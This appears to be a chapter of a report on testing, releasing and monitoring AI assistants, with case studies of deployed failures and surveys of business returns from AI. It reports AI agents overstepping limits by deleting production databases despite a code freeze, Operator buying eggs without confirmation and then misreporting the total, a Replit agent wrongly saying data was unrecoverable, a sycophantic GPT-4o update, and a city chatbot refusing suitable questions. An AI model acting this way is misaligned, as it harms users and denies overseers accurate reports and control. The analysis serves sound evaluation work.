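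A team can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of rare failures. If it sees no failures in n independent cases, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. With 300 cases and no failures, that limit is about 1%. The rule works because an assistant that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n cases, and this chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

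Testing for very rare failures can take an impractical number of prompts. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA gives. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose the shop's 300 cases are 30 customer messages, each worded in ten ways. If the assistant understands one version, it will probably understand the other nine. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%. Cases that arrive on the same day or concern the same product can also be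 correlated.

A team should run each test case several times, because an assistant can pass a case on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. But running 100 cases five times gives a less precise result than running 500 different cases once. If half the variation in results comes from differences between cases, the five runs narrow the margin of error from about ±6 points to ±4.6, whereas 500 different cases would narrow it to ±2.6. In 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a report on statistical models that separate variation between cases from variation between runs and estimate how hard each question is. It tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

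### Thresholds that depend on the harm

One overall pass mark would treat a brusque reply and a payment to the wrong person as equal failures. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, where even a rare failure is unacceptable, and comparisons for the rest. A new version can be compared with the old one, for example, or with the people who do the job now. The shop might settle on something like this:

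| Requirement | Grader | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays the wrong person or more than the price | Code | No failures in 300 cases, and a block in the payment system |
| Never reveals another customer's data | Code, then a clerk | No failures in 300 cases, and restricted access |
| Makes the right decision on the refund | Code, using answers agreed by clerks | At least 95%, and no worse than the clerks |
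| Explains how to return the goods | Model grader checked against clerks | At least 95% |
| Is clear and polite | Clerks, on a sample | No worse than the previous version |

The cases in the first two rows need a safeguard outside the model because a test with no failures is weak evidence at this scale. If the shop handles 500 requests a day, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost five wrong payments a day.

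The team must also decide whether 95% refers to the test score or to the true pass rate. An assistant that passes 190 of 200 cases scores 95%, but its true rate could easily be 92%. It would have to pass about 196 cases for the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 95%.

Litmus, a Singapore government service, combines both types of threshold. It sends an application about 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and its default pass mark is 95% safe responses. But a single failure of the most harmful kind, such as specialised advice that could hurt someone, requires investigation regardless of the total score.

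### Releasing the assistant in stages

The safest first stage is silent running, in which clerks keep handling every request while the assistant drafts decisions that no customer sees. The team can read each case where the assistant and the clerk disagree, and sometimes the clerk will be wrong. Silent running quickly produces many realistic cases, but it can't show how customers would react to the assistant's replies or whether they would answer its questions.

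The shop can then give the assistant to a small, randomly chosen share of customers and leave the rest with the clerks as a comparison group. Without that group, a rise in complaints caused by a bad batch of boots would look like the assistant's fault.

Giving the assistant only a small share of customers limits the damage it can do, but the team then needs longer to detect problems. Suppose 2% of customers complain when clerks handle their refund and 3% when the assistant does. If the shop sends a tenth of its customers to the assistant, it needs about 2,450 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 500 refund requests a day in total, that takes seven weeks. Splitting customers evenly would take about 15 days, but would expose five times as many people to the assistant each day. A pilot of a few days can therefore catch only obvious problems.

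The team should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant and who has the authority to do so. It also has to keep the old model version, instructions, search index and settings together, since restoring only one of them creates a combination nobody has tested. Rolling back the software won't recover refunds already paid, which is another reason to start with small refunds.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

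On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

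The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally had good results, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users, so they didn't target flattery.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. In this case, some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No release test measured it, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed the staff's vague unease against good test results and released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

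The user data were a weaker check than they seemed. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial alone. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a flattering answer could do well in both training and testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The shoe shop could easily make the same mistake, since an assistant that approves every refund will get excellent ratings from customers.

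By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and against good A/B results.
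- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who could give direct feedback.
- Even small updates would come with an announcement and a list of known limitations.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, likened OpenAI's account to "a good outage postmortem", but it contains few numbers. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the A/B test or say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without the second figure, outsiders can't tell how many good releases the new rule would delay. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured the same approval more precisely. It might have helped to treat "slightly off" as a reason to read more conversations and work out a criterion before launch, much as Shankar and colleagues' participants did when they found a new kind of bad output.

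### Monitoring and retesting

After release, the shop should have clerks grade a random sample of live cases every week. Complaints are not enough, because few customers complain about a refund that is too large.

There is little official guidance on monitoring AI products after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Workshop participants complained of a lack of standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others didn't know what to do once they had found an anomaly, or how to review logs without invading users' privacy. The report doesn't prescribe methods for solving these problems.

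NIST has also published two drafts for comment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January, gives guidance on automated tests to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The shop would still need to set its own thresholds if it used either draft.

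The team should test again after every change to the model, instructions, search index or tools. It should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at the cases where the result changed. Suppose that, out of 200 cases, 12 go from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass. The score drops by 4 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The team should still read the 12 new failures, because a single wrong payment among them matters more than the average score.

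The grader needs the same care, as the title of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests. If the supplier retires the model used for grading, the assistant's score may change even though the assistant hasn't. The shop can check for this by having the new grader mark any saved replies that the clerks have already graded.

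## Documented failures of products in use

Some faults reach users however well a team tests, and a few of those are documented in court rulings, official audits or newspapers. These records often explain a single failure better than an experiment could, because they include who relied on the product, what they lost and what the company did afterwards.

### Two chatbots that misstated the rules

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that contradicted this advice, since the airline's policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline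 for almost three months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Moffatt got no refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

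The case may not involve generative AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the ruling doesn't settle whether it used generative AI. Moffatt's conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have displayed text someone at the airline had written. In that case, the stored information was wrong and a better model would have made no difference. The legal risk for companies is the same either way. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when a chatbot invents a policy.

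New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules, and within months reporters found it giving advice that would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it said that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, describes an exchange in which the chatbot gave some information about tips and then concluded from it that employers may take a share of them. This suggests a fault in the model's reasoning more than a failed search.

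*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported in April 2024 that the city was keeping the chatbot running. Officials added warnings, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would accept. By summer 2025, the chatbot was refusing suitable questions, such as ones about rubbish collection and business licences, replying that it only covered New York City government topics. The narrowing may have caused these refusals.

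The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives examples of inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about business waste, they got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. Asking about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" produced a useful answer, but "kid 5 year old" did not. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

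The city's technology office claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The auditors objected that this was based on the number of prompts recorded, and that accuracy as a share of all questions asked was between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors put dissatisfaction at 71% of ratings, while the office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Neither is a good estimate of dissatisfaction, because the office's figure counts unrated answers as satisfactory and the auditors' figure is probably too high, as annoyed users have more reason to leave a rating.

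The chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. A better model would probably have avoided much of the bad advice, but the city also chose to leave a public service in "beta testing" for more than two years, and the technology office told the auditors it had no plans to change that.

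### References and an address that nobody checked

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the consultancy Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system the department uses to automate welfare penalties. After Deloitte's report came out, a welfare academic told a journalist that it contained a significant number of errors, according to correspondence released by the department. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and, as Paoli (2025) reported, contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

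Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the government in September. Just before finishing the report, its team had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations and asked the tools to complete them in the required style. The team had also asked them to shorten its summary of a court case. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. These tasks look clerical, so staff may have checked the results less carefully than they would a finding. But asking a model to "complete" a citation can lead it to make up missing details.

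In that letter, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department maintained that the substance of the review still stood, and published a corrected version in October 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that the department replaced that version with another in February 2026.

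A newer model would probably have invented fewer references. Looking up each reference would have exposed all the invented ones, whichever model produced them.

In 2026 Inland Fireworks, a company in New South Wales, asked ChatGPT how to challenge the state safety regulator's seizure of A$80,000 worth of imported fireworks. The answer included an incorrect email address. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission never received it. Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to accept the application or allow more time. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* puts the cost of destroying the fireworks, which the company has to pay, at more than A$100,000. Either the model or an employee could probably have found the right address by checking the Commission's website.

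### A purchase the user hadn't approved

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses its own web browser, in January 2025. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop could deliver. It found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen for $13.19 through the delivery service Instacart. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert, and Operator then misreported the total as $19.68.

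Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes a copy of OpenAI's standing instructions for Operator, which told the model to get final confirmation before "submitting purchases". Fowler had logged in to grocery services that held saved credit cards, so when the model did not ask for confirmation, nothing else stopped the payment.

OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and promised stricter confirmation requirements. In May it replaced Operator's model with one based on o3. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of test cases, against 92% for the old one. The old model had therefore skipped about one confirmation in twelve even in tests, so the failure was not a one-off. The new model asked for confirmation in every financial transaction tested, which is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. If there were 50, the true failure rate could be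 as high as about 6%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes Operator's successor, which took over Operator's abilities in July and extended its controls. Software that holds every purchase for approval would be safer than relying on an instruction, but Fowler already found Operator's constant pauses to ask for information to be one of its biggest limitations.

### Agents that deleted data

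Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Afterwards, the agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

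The warnings didn't change what the agent could do. Replit used a single database for development and live data, and the agent had full access to it. Lemkin admits he never imagined that the two were the same. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases, easier restoration and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's documentation now describes development and production databases that run on different infrastructure. SaaStr thinks this separation would have prevented the deletion but that users still can't truly enforce a code freeze.

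Similar accidents have continued with newer models. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the production database. The backups were lost too, according to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. The deletion happened too quickly for a person watching the screen to step in. The company needed to keep the key out of the agent's reach and store a backup where the agent couldn't delete it.

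Reports of two other cases give less detail. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. In October, an unsupervised agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* puts the loss at hundreds of days of work, so presumably nobody had a complete backup.

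The Opus 5 case is the clearest evidence that a better model isn't enough to prevent such accidents, because Opus 5 was much more capable than anything Lemkin could have used a year earlier. But a single case can't show whether these accidents have become rarer per task.

### Job cuts based on a voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone line. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that these were half of 90 planned cuts. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). Staff told their union that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took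 the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised, let the employees choose between staying, moving within the bank and leaving with a payment, and began reviewing its procedures. Information Age also reports that the payments company Klarna rehired some service staff after replacing them with chatbots.

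None of this shows that the voice bot worked badly, since it could have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand rose by more than that. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. A better bot might have taken more calls, but the bank would still have been cutting jobs based on a forecast, when it could have waited until staff were answering fewer calls.

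### Which part failed

Most of these failures have more than one cause, so the table lists each case under the part where a fix would most reliably have prevented the harm.

| Failed part | Case | Reported cost | Would a better model alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | New York City's chatbot | Nearly $600,000 to build its foundations | Probably much of the bad advice |
| Retrieved information | Air Canada's chatbot | C$812.02 | Probably not, and it may not have used a generative model |
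| Permissions | OpenAI's Operator | $31.43 | Probably, since its successor asked before every purchase tested |
| Permissions | Replit's agent | About 2,400 records, later recovered | Not reliably |
| Permissions | PocketOS's database | Production database and backups | Not reliably |
| Human review | Deloitte's report | Refund of just over A$97,000 | Probably fewer errors, but perhaps not none |
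| Human review | Inland Fireworks | A$80,000 of stock and over A$100,000 to destroy it | Probably |
| Management decision | Commonwealth Bank | 45 redundancies, later withdrawn | No |

Only one of the eight cases appears under model output, partly because of the sorting rule. In six of them, all but the bank and possibly the airline, a model gave a wrong answer or took a wrong action. Sorting by where each failure started would therefore put most cases under model output. Shao and colleagues' test for integration defects has the same bias as the sorting rule, because one more check could have stopped almost any failure.

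A better model makes fewer mistakes, while restricted permissions limit the damage from those that remain. Restrictions also prevent some useful work, since an agent that can't change live data can't repair it. Permissions offer little protection against wrong advice, as in New York, because the harm comes from what people do with the answer. In such cases, the quality of the model and its sources matters much more.

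### What case reports leave out

The number of cases in each row of the table doesn't show how common each cause is, because it depends on which failures became public. Operator bought the eggs for a newspaper columnist, Lemkin had an audience on social media, and Deloitte's client published the report where an academic could read the footnotes. The same invented reference in a private company's internal report might never come to light. News coverage also favours dramatic accidents. A refund assistant that doesn't tell customers to post the boots back is unlikely to make the news, though over a year it could cost a shop more than one deleted file.

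Case reports also don't record how often a product worked. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents included roughly 8,000 that appeared irreversible. If one in a thousand of those had gone badly wrong, there would have been eight accidents, and the press might not have heard about any of them. Four reported deletions therefore can't establish whether agents are dangerous or safer than the average programmer.

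A fair comparison would also need to count the mistakes people make doing the same work, which rarely make the news. The Air Canada ruling contains two arithmetic errors. Rivers gave the total of the two fares Moffatt had paid as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and made another C$10 error in calculating the reduced fare. Together, the errors cost Moffatt C$20.

The first account of a failure often comes from someone with a stake in it. Lemkin was the harmed customer, the union was in a legal dispute with the bank, and New York's technology office was defending its own product. Suppliers sometimes publish detailed accounts of their own failures, as OpenAI did after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic did after its server faults. None of the companies in the table has published anything as thorough, though Deloitte's letter comes close.

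An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. Fortune reported that Replit's agent "admitted" to running unauthorised commands and "panicking". A model generates such an explanation afterwards in response to a question, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the deletion. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored. Lemkin told Fortune that the next time the agent claimed to have deleted a database, the right response would be to challenge it.

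Early reports can also get basic facts wrong. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, when Anthropic only supplied the model. The error matters to anyone trying to work out whether the model, the editor or the customer's own setup was at fault.

A single case can disprove a claim that something is impossible. The well-documented case from July 2025 is enough to show that a clear instruction, even when repeated, does not reliably keep an agent away from live data, and that the agent needs a real restriction.

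### How incident databases count

Incident databases collect such cases, making similar ones easier to find. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* covers the egg purchase, and its only source is Fowler's column. Software categorized the incident, listing the AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The categories leave out the saved credit cards and the missing block on payments. The entry also names Instacart among the alleged developers and deployers of the AI, although in Fowler's account the company only sold the eggs.

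If a later case involves the same system, causes and harms as an earlier incident, the database lists it as a "variant" of that incident. If Operator had made a hundred more unapproved purchases in the same way, the database would still count one incident. Variants don't need to have been published elsewhere, so users can add cases that journalists missed. The number of reports per incident mostly reflects publicity. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, has 28 reports, while Operator's purchase has one.

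The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. It uses AI to write the summaries and warns that they don't represent its official views. One entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classing the event as an incident, but Lemkin, the user whose database was deleted, got the data back. Counting permanent losses from entries like this one would give the wrong total.

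The largest relevant count is Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells a product for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Even a neutral count couldn't show whether agents are becoming safer. If companies use ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to cause an accident, the number of accidents still rises fivefold.

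These databases are more useful as a source of test cases. The shoe shop could search them for failures involving payments and add each one to its own set of difficult cases, starting with an agent that pays when the customer only asked about the price.

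## Surveys of companies on what they gain from AI

Published failures don't show how often companies profit from AI, so researchers and consultancies ask the companies. The best-known result, that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), but the report doesn't support that claim. It was published by MIT's Project NANDA, which develops software that lets AI agents work together. The report's figures suggest that about three-quarters of the organisations that had piloted a specialised tool had not seen a marked benefit by mid-2025, and even that estimate may rest on only about ten organisations.

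### Where the 95% comes from

The news article *Study reveals most companies struggle to benefit from generative AI* describes 150 interviews with executives and a survey of 350 employees. But the report itself lists interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The research ran from January to June 2025.

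The 95% comes from a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. The last column below shows successes as a share of pilots.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

Five percent of organisations succeeded with a task-specific AI tool. The other 95% include the 80% that never piloted one, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The headline figure of 95% also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which did much better.

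The report doesn't give the number of organisations the chart covers. If it covers all 52 that gave interviews, 5% is about three of them, and the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%.

It also defines success in more than one way. A note to the chart counts a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that staff use every day for a modest benefit would count as a failure. The appendix instead requires use beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. The summary describes the 5% as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", and says 95% of organisations get "zero return".

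The research could not establish that returns were zero. A procurement executive at a drug company told the researchers that it was hard to put a figure on a tool that helps a team work faster. That company may well have a real return that it cannot measure. Large companies also took nine months or more to go from pilot to full use, so some projects may have been judged at six months, before they were finished. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the six-month window could understate success.

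The headlines omitted these qualifications. Estrada's Fortune article (2025), which helped to spread the claim, was headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) extended the claim to AI business investments in general.

### Outside partners and internal builds

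The report's second much-quoted finding is that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. This does not necessarily mean that buying works twice as well as building.

These figures may not be success rates. The text presents them that way, but a table lists 66% and 33% under the heading "% of Deployments", which could mean that two-thirds of all deployed tools came from partnerships. Challapally and colleagues also admit that they lack precise data on how many projects companies started, which is needed to calculate a success rate. If the figures are success rates, they must be based on a looser definition of success than the chart, because any average of 67% and 33% is at least 33%, while in the chart only 25% of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded with one.

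Even with sound figures, the comparison would be unfair. The 67% covers partnerships using customised tools that can learn from feedback, while the 33% covers internal projects in general. The partnership figure may therefore leave out the worst products on the market. Companies may also build their own tools mainly for problems that no supplier has solved. According to the report itself, companies that choose partners may have more skilled buyers or a different attitude to risk. A fair test would randomly assign similar projects to the two methods.

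The finding may also be out of date. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. That shows building has become more attractive, but not that the software they build works well.

### The reasons people give for failure

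People at the 52 organisations rated how often they met various obstacles. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concerns about the quality of the model's output second, ahead of poor user experience, lack of executive support and difficulty managing change. Yet the report lists as a myth the idea that companies are held back mainly by model quality, legal problems, data or risk. It attributes the difficulty to tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works.

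Users did complain about this. A lawyer said that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but repeated the same mistakes and had to be told the context every time. But the report also recommends agents with memory and names NANDA among the frameworks that will help provide them, so its authors have an interest in this diagnosis.

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*, an older study published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, gives a different list. RAND interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They described leaders who misunderstood or failed to explain the problem, a lack of suitable data, a preference for new technology over users' needs, weak infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI. Engineers may be quicker to blame managers than themselves. The study also covers AI projects in general, many of which trained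 a model on the company's own data. A company that rents a general model needs less training data, but misunderstanding the problem is just as damaging.

The most similar recent company survey asked about projects that never started. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. Among companies that had not invested in AI that year, 42% thought the technology was too immature, 36% said their workforce was untrained and 36% had privacy concerns. Like the NANDA ratings, these answers combine doubts about the model with doubts about the company.

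### How many companies use AI

A Census Bureau survey cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) found that 25.0% of US business establishments now use AI, and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The second figure presumably includes most current users. Other surveys give far higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of companies use AI.

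| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, latest | Establishments using AI in any business function | 25% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Companies that invested in AI in 2025 | 59% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Companies with some current use | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |

Company size explains part of the spread, because most businesses are small and small businesses use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The wording of the question also affects the results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and TechInformed reports that the share of firms answering yes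 had reached about 10%. The broader question about any business function gave about 18% at the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The jump between the two series is largely due to the change of question.

All of these numbers are poor measures of how heavily a company uses AI. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

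### How many report a gain

McKinsey's survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents attribute at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in the summer of 2025. So more than a third of respondents to a much larger survey saw some effect on profit around the time the NANDA report announced zero return at 95% of organisations.

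Only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant. That is close to NANDA's 5%, and it could be misreported as a 94% failure rate. The choice of threshold clearly affects these figures more than any disagreement between the two surveys does. Both surveys rely on people's opinions, and McKinsey's respondents range from chief executives to junior staff, some of whom may never have seen their company's accounts.

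By contrast, 80% of respondents say AI has made them more productive. Some probably overestimate this, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Even real time savings don't automatically produce profit. If the shoe shop's clerks save five hours a week and spend them writing kinder emails, the shop's wage bill and sales may both stay the same.

Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap among financial executives. On average, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. A company whose revenue rose 1% and whose workforce shrank 0.5% because of AI would have gained 1.5%. The average gain by this method was 0.6%. The researchers call this a measured gain, but it also comes from the executives' own estimates. Both averages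 include companies that had spent nothing on AI.

Yotzov and colleagues found smaller gains. In *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the NBER's summary of their paper, 89% of executives report no effect on productivity over the past three years, and the average gain is 0.29%. That is far below the 1.8% gain in a single year, although the surveys took place at nearly the same time. The companies and countries differ, but a gap this large suggests that executives are guessing.

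### What company records show

Several economists have used records of sales, work or wages instead. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its sellers' business software in 2024. They compared sellers who adopted it with similar sellers who didn't. Among businesses with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mainly through more orders. Adoption wasn't random, so sellers who were about to grow anyway may have been more likely to adopt the tool, though a second statistical method gave similar results.

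This result is much better than any executive survey would suggest. That may be partly because sellers had nothing to integrate, since the platform supplied the models, the data and finished applications. NANDA's interviewees had mostly dealt with tools that needed fitting to one company's systems, and they called many of these tools brittle.

Small and young businesses may also have fewer habits to change. A JPMorganChase Institute study of 124,000 small US businesses is consistent with this. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* that the gain of about $47,000 came in the first year, and that firms at least eight years old saw none. The difference could be due to something other than age, such as industry.

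In larger organisations, delays at one stage of work can limit the benefit of gains at an earlier stage. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at writing code, but their firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

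Danish wage records cast doubt on another survey answer. More than 90% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, relative to earlier trends, employment at these firms was 11% lower than at firms that hadn't adopted AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which had hired less rather than dismissed people. A manager who leaves a post unfilled may not think of that as an effect of AI. The study can't fully rule out that firms with worsening prospects were more likely to adopt AI, and it doesn't measure profit.

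Effects on the whole economy are still hard to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

### Why returns might be low

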